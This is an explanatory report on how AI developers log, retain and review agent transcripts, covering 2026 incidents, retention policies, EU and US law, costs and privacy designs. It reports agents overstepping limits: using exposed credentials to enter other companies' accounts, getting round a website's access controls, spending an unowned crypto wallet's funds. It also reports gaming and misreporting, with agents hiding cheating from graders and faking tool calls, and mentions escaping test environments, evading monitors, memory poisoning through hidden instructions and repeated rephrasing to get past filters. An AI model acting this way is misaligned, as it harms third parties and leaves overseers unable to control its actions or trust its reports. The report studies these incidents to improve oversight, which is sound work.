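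Models behaved similarly in other tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during safety testing in the UK, and Irregular's case involving an OpenAI model closely resembled Anthropic's case.

### OpenAI's growing list of incidents

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe. CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI and outside experts were going through logs from earlier in the year to reconstruct further incidents.

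Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective were the first to find one of the incidents. In early September, they reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The wiki's moderators had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

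OpenAI's staff had apparently known about the wiki for some time. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses viewed the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down, but they could not confirm this without OpenAI's records. The case weakens the argument for leaving log searches to the developer's discretion, because a developer can find an incident, stop it and tell nobody. This incident became public only because the wiki kept its own history.

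OpenAI's first reports under its new rules described six incidents (Forlini, 17 September 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, the company's disclosure page listed 19. The earliest was from January and most were from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest entries described events in June, three of which OpenAI did not learn about until August or September.

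In one of the four, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting round the site's access controls. It reasoned several times about whether this was ethical and went ahead. The automated grader marked some of its responses incorrect but others correct. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. It reasoned that anyone could have stolen the funds and that they were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

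Most of the incidents happened in the spring and early summer, so the number published by October depended mainly on how much of the log OpenAI had searched and what it had decided to disclose. The list's growth therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models were getting worse, and a developer with a short list may have searched less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

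The review was also expensive, if a report by the trade site Auton AI News is right. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, puts the cost at half a million dollars a day and the amount of data at 50 petabytes, and reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The data is about 650 times the size of a 20-trillion-token training corpus, and one day of the review would cost more than twice the estimated first-year cost of an infini-gram index of that corpus. The comparison is rough, because looking up phrases takes far less computation than having a model judge whether an agent did something wrong.

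Much larger counts have also circulated. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The steps included escaping test environments, creating messageboards and trying to get round monitors. But the total also included failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most cases were not known to have harmed anyone.

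The figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding of only four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, because the two counts use very different thresholds. For example, in an experiment where escaping the test environment was the only way to finish the task, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 700,000 such runs would produce more than 10,000 attempts, possibly none of which would reach a real system. A count of incidents is hard to interpret unless the developer also states how many transcripts it searched, what it counted as an incident and how many of the tests invited the behaviour.

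### Whose logs these were

Most of the transcripts in these cases came from the developers' own tests and training runs. OpenAI could have promised zero data retention to every business customer and still learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same is true of Anthropic's four incidents. The cases are therefore a strong reason to keep internal logs for many months, but they have much less bearing on whether a developer should keep a hospital's prompts.

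Customers' logs could still be useful. Mills's sources said that some of the episodes under investigation took place in the real world, not in tests. Safeguards differ between tests and ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents became more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. If ordinary use is that much safer, a search of customers' logs would find fewer such incidents per transcript. But far more is at stake for customers than in an artificial test, and an agent that makes the same mistake while working for them may already have access to their files.

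Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A developer that trains or tests its models on users' data can therefore end up with private material in its internal logs, where a customer's deletion settings may not apply.

Nearly all of these searches relied on agents writing their reasoning in fairly plain words. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited safety researchers who warned that changes to the written reasoning of the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could make misbehaviour harder to detect and investigations like these harder to repeat. OpenAI had relied on some of these researchers for the Hugging Face investigation. Without readable reasoning, a developer could still search its agents' commands for web addresses, as Anthropic did in the first stage of its largest search. In the cryptocurrency wallet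 case, the commands would have shown that the agent spent the money, but not that it had first considered whether it was allowed to.

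## What logs contain, how long they are kept and what that costs

The incidents of 2026 came to light largely because OpenAI and Anthropic had kept detailed transcripts of their own tests. A developer has to decide what to record, and when to delete it, before it knows which runs will matter. Storage is cheap enough that its price shouldn't determine either decision, but making the text searchable, protecting it and reading it cost far more.

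### The fields of an agent's log

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the causes of an incident into flaws in the system (such as bad training data), circumstances of the particular run (such as a web page with hidden instructions), and errors in how the agent handled the information it had. Different records reveal different causes. For example, only the text of the web page shows what the hidden instructions were. The agent's written reasoning can help with any of the three kinds of cause, but it isn't conclusive, because it sometimes differs from the reasoning behind the agent's answer.

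Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain, including what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who passed it the task, and with what permissions. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose a log format for coding agents in *Agentic process evidence*. They describe the design but don't report a trial of it.

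The table applies these lists to the imagined financial assistant that bought a fraudulent product for a client.

| Field | What it would hold in this case | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The client's request and the firm's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for the purchase |
| Outside content | The full text, or exact version, of each document the assistant read | Whether a document contained hidden instructions |
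| Reasoning | What the assistant wrote before choosing the product | Whether it misread a document or knowingly broke a rule |
| Tool calls and results | The order it placed and the reply, including any error | What it did, and whether the tool worked |
| Memory | Each note it saved or read, with the date | When a false belief entered, and from where |
| Versions | The exact model, tools and surrounding software | Whether the trouble began with an update |
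| Identity and delegation | Whose account it used and who passed on the task | Whether it had the right to trade |
| Approvals | Which adviser approved the trade, if any | Whether a person could have stopped it |
| Settings | Values that control randomness in the model's output | How to rerun the case under the same conditions |

Several versions of a model can share a name. Kainan and Hershman's format has one entry for the model the software requested, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and another for the dated version that answered. Both are optional, presumably because the software running the agent may not have this information. But without the exact version, an investigator can't match the incident to the developer's record of changes, or tell whether two incidents involved the same version.

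Pustozerova and colleagues also want logs to record what an agent was allowed to do separately from what it did. For example, a firm may have designed its assistant to trade only with an adviser's approval, but that check may have failed in one run. A list of the tools available to the agent also doesn't show which ones it used. The researchers compare this to Android apps, which often ask for more permissions than they need.

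A log can also be complete and still hard to interpret. A browser agent's log may show that it clicked at a certain point on the screen, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked a button marked "approve". Some relevant facts may not be in the transcript. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a browser agent whose snapshots don't show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. It recommends recording the state of each tool before and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

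### An example with the memory field missing

Suppose a client forwards the financial assistant a newsletter in February. The newsletter contains a hidden instruction to remember that the firm has vetted a certain fund, and the assistant saves this as a note. Nothing else happens until September, when the client asks for a safe place to put $20,000. The assistant reads the note and buys the fund.

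If the log includes changes to memory, an investigator can look up the note, find the session in which the assistant saved it and open the newsletter. They can then search other clients' memories for the same note. If the log leaves out those changes, the September transcript shows only that the assistant read a note saying the firm had vetted the fund. An employee, an attacker or the assistant could have written the note, the assistant by mistake. The firm might delete the note and replace a model that was working normally, while the newsletter kept reaching other clients.

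The log also has to go back far enough. The firm would need its February transcripts in September, so it would have lost the newsletter even if it had kept every field for six months.

### How long developers keep customers' records

Developers' policies for business customers most commonly set a retention period of 30 days. OpenAI's developer documentation covers its API, and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* covers its chatbot. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers businesses, and *Covered Models* sets separate rules for its most capable models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers its chatbot and *Abuse monitoring* covers its API, while Google Cloud has its own terms for larger customers. The remaining policy is *Enterprise FAQs* from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which develops Grok.

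| Product | Usual period | Longer for some content | Shorter for some customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | If security or the law requires it | None listed |
| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Some features store content until the customer deletes it | Zero data retention, with approval |
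| Anthropic: Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years, with identifying details removed, if the user allows training | None listed |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged | Zero data retention, by agreement |
| Anthropic: Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | During a safety investigation | A temporary exception for some Fable customers |
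| Google: Gemini app | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | None listed | None listed |
| Google Cloud: most Google models | No routine abuse log | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts | Exempt by default under a negotiated master agreement |
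| Google Cloud: designated Anthropic and OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | None listed | Zero data retention, if the model's provider approves |
| SpaceXSI: Grok API | Up to 30 days | If the law requires it | By written agreement |

Most of these periods are maximums, so an investigator who asks for a record on the twentieth day can't be sure it still exists. Anthropic's rule for its most capable models is the only one in the table that sets a minimum of 30 days.

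Anthropic may keep flagged content much longer, up to two years for the text and seven for the scores from its safety classifiers, so for the last five years the scores may be the only record that something looked wrong. This works well for abuse that a classifier recognises. If the classifier misses an incident, Anthropic deletes the transcript on the normal schedule, and investigators have the least other evidence in those cases.

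Some data may be kept even when a customer has turned on zero data retention. OpenAI distinguishes its abuse-monitoring logs from "application state", the content that a feature has to store to work. Its API for running agents isn't eligible for zero retention and may store content until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has zero retention for everything else. A bank that uses this feature may therefore have more records of its agents than it expects.

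Customers can also keep their own logs. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Google logs standard calls to the Gemini API by default in projects created since 26 October 2026. Google says the logs are private to the customer, who can turn them off, and expire after 55 days unless the customer changes the setting. The default helps a small firm that would not have thought about logs until something went wrong.

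All of these policies concern customers' data. They don't commit the developers to keeping transcripts of their own tests and training runs for any set period.

### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs of systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are stand-alone, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery.

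Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the purposes include identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system once it is on the market. Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

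Pustozerova and colleagues note that the articles don't prescribe log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a firm might comply for years without recording enough to explain the hidden newsletter. They also warn that keeping logs for six months may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have started. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties.

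Even after those dates, the rules won't cover many of the cases that prompted the debate. A general-purpose coding agent doesn't count as high-risk just because it is very capable, and a developer's internal hacking test is not one of the listed uses. The financial assistant probably isn't one either, since the listed financial uses are mainly credit scoring and some kinds of insurance.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and most of the large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the EU's AI Office. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.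 The reports must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, and the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years.

This five-year rule preserves paperwork about incidents the developer has already noticed, so it would not have saved the transcript of a break-in nobody had discovered. Still, a developer that has promised a root-cause analysis has good reason to keep the evidence it would need for one.

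### Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that make developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that doesn't report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version of the New York law replaced its earlier definition of an incident with California's. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

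*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that this definition made it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

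The fourth kind does not require harm, but it has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But one could also say that they simply used every available means to finish the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it.
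- This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents were taking a hacking test, but it wasn't designed to see whether they would attack a real company.
- The way it happens must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack was a long way from the mass injury or damage that the laws have in mind.

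The case that the first condition was met became stronger when OpenAI found that some agents had tried to hide cheating from the automated grader. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review in which roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked tool calls. A lawyer could still dispute whether fooling a grader counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. But that argument requires the transcripts, so a developer that keeps poor logs may never learn that it has something to report.

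The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident. If SB 53 covered the break-in that Claude carried out in April, Anthropic's 15-day deadline would have started in late July, when it found the transcript. If a developer never searched its logs, its deadline would never start. This gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to prefer fewer searches, unless the law also requires developers to search.

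According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws require incident reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. They want officials to be able to ask how the developer detected an incident, how long detection took and whether similar events had happened before. Only a developer with good records could answer the last two questions reliably. They would also extend reporting to unexpected events and security failures that haven't yet harmed anyone, but give developers more time to report less urgent cases so that staff can deal with the problem first.

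### Retention periods against real delays

The incidents of 2026 provide a rough test of these periods. The table shows how long each incident went unnoticed, and whether the transcript would have survived if the developer had deleted its logs after 30 days or six months. Where only the month is public, the table gives the delay as a range.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Found | Delay | In a 30-day log | In a six-month log |
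|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agent spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | 67–96 days | No | Yes |
| Earliest break-in found in Anthropic's July search | April | 23–24 July | 84–114 days | No | Yes |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 182–242 days | No | No |

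If logs had been kept for only 30 days, investigators on 20 July would have had a record of the Hugging Face attack but not of its origins. The logs would have started on 20 June, so they would have included the agents' takeover of the package store a few days later, but not their first note to one another on 12 May or their first route to the internet on 26 May.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for everything except the January break-in, which it would have narrowly missed. Even if the break-in happened on January 31 and Anthropic found it on August 1, the transcript would have expired on July 31.

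All of these transcripts came from internal tests, which neither the customer policies nor the EU's minimum covered. The sample is biased towards short delays because nobody can find an incident in a deleted log.

The delays depended as much on when people looked as on how hard the incidents were to find. Anthropic found the April case about a day after it began searching. If it had run the same search every month, a log of about 60 days would have been enough. A developer that reviews its logs promptly can therefore keep them for less time, but it then cannot search old transcripts again when it builds a better monitor or learns of a new kind of attack.

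### What it costs to store the text

Suppose a large developer's models read and write 10 trillion tokens a day. At about 4 bytes per token, the text takes up 40 terabytes a day, or 1.2 petabytes (1.2 million gigabytes) over 30 days. If storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping 30 days of text would cost $24,000 a month. Keeping six months of text would cost $144,000 a month, and keeping a year about $290,000.

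The volume and price are both assumptions, but only a very large error in the result would matter. At this price, storing a million tokens for six months costs about a twentieth of a cent. Google Cloud doesn't charge customers for the 30-day log it may keep when they use its restricted cybersecurity version of Gemini 4.

An agent's logs can be much larger than its transcript, because the software around the agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 5 million tokens. A developer can avoid most of this duplication by storing only what each step added. If the agent summarises its earlier work to shorten the conversation, the developer has to store both the original and the summary that the model saw, because an investigator will need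 both.

Images make logs larger. An agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen may produce hundreds of screenshots, and a 500-kilobyte screenshot takes up as much space as 125,000 tokens of text. OpenAI reportedly reviewed 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face attack. That much space would hold more than three years of text at the assumed rate of 10 trillion tokens a day, so the real volume of logs may well be far above this estimate. Even so, storing 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month, which is what the review reportedly cost every two days.

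### Indexing, securing and reviewing it

A developer can index a training corpus once but has to index new log text every day. At infini-gram's speed, indexing 10 trillion tokens a day would keep about 14 large servers busy all the time. They would cost $154,000 a month at the $15 an hour assumed earlier for each server. The index for 30 days of logs would fill 2.1 petabytes of fast disk, which would cost about $210,000 a month. The total is about $364,000 a month, or 15 times the cost of storing the text.

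Infini-gram mini would be a poor choice here. It would save about $157,000 a month on disks but need about 43 servers, bringing the total to over $500,000. A cheaper solution is to index only the parts investigators search most often, such as time, account, model version, tool names and web addresses. They could then read the full text of the few thousand transcripts that match.

Logs have to handle deletions, which a training corpus mostly avoids. When a user deletes a chat, the developer must also remove its text from the index, which is awkward when the index is a sorted list of every position in the log. The developer can make a separate index for each day and discard each one when it expires. For individual deletions, it could hide the chat from search results until it next rebuilds that day's index.

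The security risk is harder to estimate because it depends on what the log contains and how many people can search it. Pustozerova and colleagues include the authentication tokens an agent used, since these show whose permissions it had. Anyone who stole a log with working tokens could use them to enter the same accounts. A developer can reduce this danger by recording an identifier for each token instead of the token itself, but passwords and keys will still turn up in prompts and tool results.

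Companies can also collect far more than they meant to. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test, Grok Build, a coding tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI promised to delete what it had collected, but according to Axios it remained unclear whether anyone had opened the data or how customers could verify that it was gone. A company needs a separate log of who accesses its stored data to know whether anyone has opened it.

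Reviewing the log costs the most. If a small AI model could read it for $0.10 per million tokens, reading 10 trillion tokens a day would cost $1 million a day, or $30 million a month. Developers can reduce this cost by filtering the log first. Anthropic's largest search used a simple scan for signs of internet access and passed 1.9% of transcripts to Claude. If the flagged transcripts were of average length, reading 1.9% of the assumed log would cost $570,000 a month. The same filter would work badly on customers' logs because many customers want their agents to use the internet.

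People then have to check what the AI reviewer finds. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts heavily burden staff, and that making a monitor more sensitive adds to the burden. If the average transcript has 10,000 tokens, the developer's models produce a billion transcripts a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 200 people a full working day, and cost $2.5 million a month at $50 an hour.

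| Task, for 10 trillion tokens a day | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Store 30 days of text | $24,000 |
| Store six months of text | $144,000 |
| Index 30 days for exact search | $364,000 |
| Have a small AI model read 1.9% of new text | $570,000 |
| Have people check one false alarm per 100,000 transcripts | $2.5 million |
| Have a small AI model read all new text | $30 million |

Investigating a single incident is also expensive. METR's analysis cost about $400,000, enough to pay for more than a year of storage under the 30-day policy in this example.

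A developer can leave most of a log unread until somebody has a question. Cutting retention from six months to 30 days would save this developer $120,000 a month, about a fifth of what it would spend to have a small model read 1.9% of the new text.

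## Keeping logs without exposing users

Storing a month of a customer's text costs a developer very little, but it creates a copy that a thief, an employee or a court may later read. In 2025 a lawsuit overrode the deletion settings of most ChatGPT users. In 2026 Anthropic began storing text from business customers after promising in their contracts that it wouldn't. Anthropic and OpenAI both then looked for ways to detect misuse without holding the text themselves.

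### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright, and their experts were allowed to inspect its training data in the same case. The publishers wanted the chats as potential evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would be especially likely to delete the conversation.

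The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness could no longer see it, but OpenAI kept it in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, as the court clarified on 27 May. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

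OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, it still held some data from April to September, which the Times wanted it to keep. By then it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

The publishers also asked for 120 million chats. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with names and other identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

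OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave at most 2,000 that did. The judges answered that chats containing no newspaper text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. To protect users, they relied partly on the removal of identifying details and on a court order limiting who could read the sample.

The sample of 20 million conversations ended months before the preserved deleted chats began, so it came from conversations that OpenAI was keeping anyway. The other side's lawyers could obtain these conversations because OpenAI routinely stored them. As of October 2025, OpenAI had not handed the deleted chats to anyone.

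### Why removing names is not enough

In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname.

The reporters could combine many searches because AOL had filed them under one number. The ChatGPT sample consists of separate conversations, which gives an attacker less to combine, but a single long conversation may still include the user's job, town and illness. If one in a thousand conversations contained enough to identify the user, the publishers' experts would have 20,000 identifiable conversations.

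Language models have made it much easier to work out who people are from what they write. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess the location, income, sex and other attributes of Reddit users from their comments, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In 2026 a group led by Simon Lermen and Daniel Paleka used models to match pseudonymous online profiles with other profiles of the same people. When tuned so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, the method found up to 68% of the true matches, while older methods found almost none.

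These results are a serious problem for safety logs. A monitor can't tell that two harmless-looking requests are part of one attack without some sign that they came from the same person or group. Anyone who steals the log can use the same sign to collect everything that person wrote. A developer could remove the links between requests as well as the names, but the log would then be far less useful for finding attacks that span several requests.

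### Keeping summaries and deleting the text

A developer might instead keep a description of what people are doing. Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in December 2024, produces such descriptions in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as its topic and language.
2. The system groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
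4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the summaries of the remaining groups for identifying information. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The accounts broke Anthropic's rules by coordinating, although none of their conversations did so when read alone.

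Clio's minimum group size protects ordinary users but also hides a lone attacker. Clio is therefore suited to detecting a new kind of misuse by many people, but not to explaining a single break-in. An investigator who wants to know what an agent read before it attacked a server needs the transcript, not a summary that describes a thousand conversations as "help with network administration". Clio also has to process conversations before summarising them, so somebody must store them at least briefly.

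### What European data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any record about a person who is reasonably identifiable. Under its data minimisation principle, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under its storage limitation principle, the company may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Neither principle sets a time limit, so a company that keeps logs for 30 days should be able to explain why 10 wouldn't be enough.

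The GDPR allows safety logging, sometimes without each user's consent. Keeping a service secure can count as a legitimate interest, but the company has to show that the logging is necessary and that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Stricter rules apply to health data. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, observes that OpenAI doesn't define its safety exception in detail. This makes it harder for a customer to document why OpenAI might keep its data longer than usual.

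A technical improvement can therefore change what a developer may lawfully keep. If the developer can detect the same attacks while the customer holds the text, it will struggle to argue that it needs its own copy.

The law also divides responsibility for data between a model's developer and its customers. When a hospital uses a model to summarise notes, the hospital normally decides how to use its patients' data, and the developer is a "processor" that handles the data on the hospital's instructions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company as the processor for its API. A processor that uses the text for its own purposes can become legally responsible for that use.

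Encryption may help the developer here. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A developer that cannot decrypt a log could try to rely on this ruling, but the hospital with the key could not.

American health privacy law does not always prevent AI companies from keeping logs. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for health information that lets it store data with encryption, access controls and a record of who opened it. It tells organisations that handle such information to use this arrangement, and says they don't also need zero retention.

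### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Consumers noticed no difference because the company already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep their old terms only by staying with older models.

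Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites attacks that span several requests and the theft of customers' credentials as reasons to store text. Each request made with stolen credentials may look like the customer's normal work.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes another of Anthropic's examples, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

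This example is weaker support for storing text than it seems, because a developer could count the blocked requests from each account without storing the requests themselves. An attacker who asks several innocent questions in different sessions is a stronger example. No filter blocks those questions, so the monitor has to keep some record of their content.

Even that argument doesn't justify the length of the storage period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic defends storage for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why the period should be 30 days. European law may require a company to justify the specific period it chooses.

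Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients, rewrite contracts and arrange audits. Some firms must also follow rules about who may read legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. The firms' own reviewers have the training and clearance to read this material, but Anthropic's don't.

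The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark with private questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because, under the rule, Anthropic would have stored the questions.

### Moving the logs to the customer

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, describes the version that uses customer storage. When a safety classifier refers a request or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the request and the answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored.

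OpenAI began to offer the system to API customers in phases on 22 September. Its developer documentation now covers the system, refers to a technical white paper, and includes a version called Private Retention. In this version, OpenAI itself stores encrypted text but excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. OpenAI can impose this version on a particular customer by giving written notice and then making a model unavailable to that customer under zero retention.

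Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, after consulting more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer has to pay its cloud provider for storage and find staff to handle the alerts, which is easier for a large bank than for a small clinic.

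By 4 December, Anthropic listed the system among its standard arrangements, and eligible organisations could use its strongest models under it. They lose some features, including Anthropic's hosted service for running agents and its service for processing requests in large batches.

Until the new system reaches them, some eligible customers can use Fable models with ordinary zero retention. Anthropic still checks their requests as they arrive but can't store them for comparison. In August, it had called such storage essential. The company seems to have decided that a temporary gap in monitoring vetted customers was better than losing them.

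Both companies' software has to decrypt text to read it, so a promise that employees can't see the text doesn't cover the company's systems. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, discusses techniques that could enforce the promise about employees through technology as well as policy. One is confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a program's memory even from the people who operate the machine. Another is remote attestation, in which the hardware certifies which program is running, so that a customer can release its key only to a version it has approved. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining difficulties. An updated monitor might send out more information than the old one did, so the customer has to evaluate it before releasing the key.

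### One series of requests under three designs

Suppose someone sends a model four requests over nine days through a bank's API account. They first ask how a published flaw in a remote-login product works, then ask for a script that runs commands on many machines at once. Next they ask which of those commands a common security tool would record, and finally they ask for a program that compresses a folder and uploads it. The bank's security team might make any one of these requests, but together they look like preparation for a theft.

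| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with customer storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | All four requests and answers | Those that a classifier or sampling rule selects | Activity data over a rolling window |
| Where it sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the bank's cloud storage | In the bank's cloud storage |
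| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, though some customers can add their own | OpenAI and, if it adds its own key, the bank | The bank |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged text, through a logged process | The type and severity of the alert | No text, unless the bank shares it |
| Who can reconstruct the series | Anthropic | The bank, if its own logs or the stored records are complete | The bank |

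Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic could read all four requests and check whether similar ones had come from another customer's account.

OpenAI's design might not keep the question about a published flaw, because it is so ordinary that the classifier may not refer it and the sampling rule probably won't select it. An alert on the ninth day might then lead to a record of the last two requests but not the first.

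Anthropic's newer design is meant to analyse a window of traffic, so it may preserve more of the sequence. But Help Net Security notes that the company hasn't disclosed how long the window is. An attacker who waits long enough between requests could keep them out of the same window.

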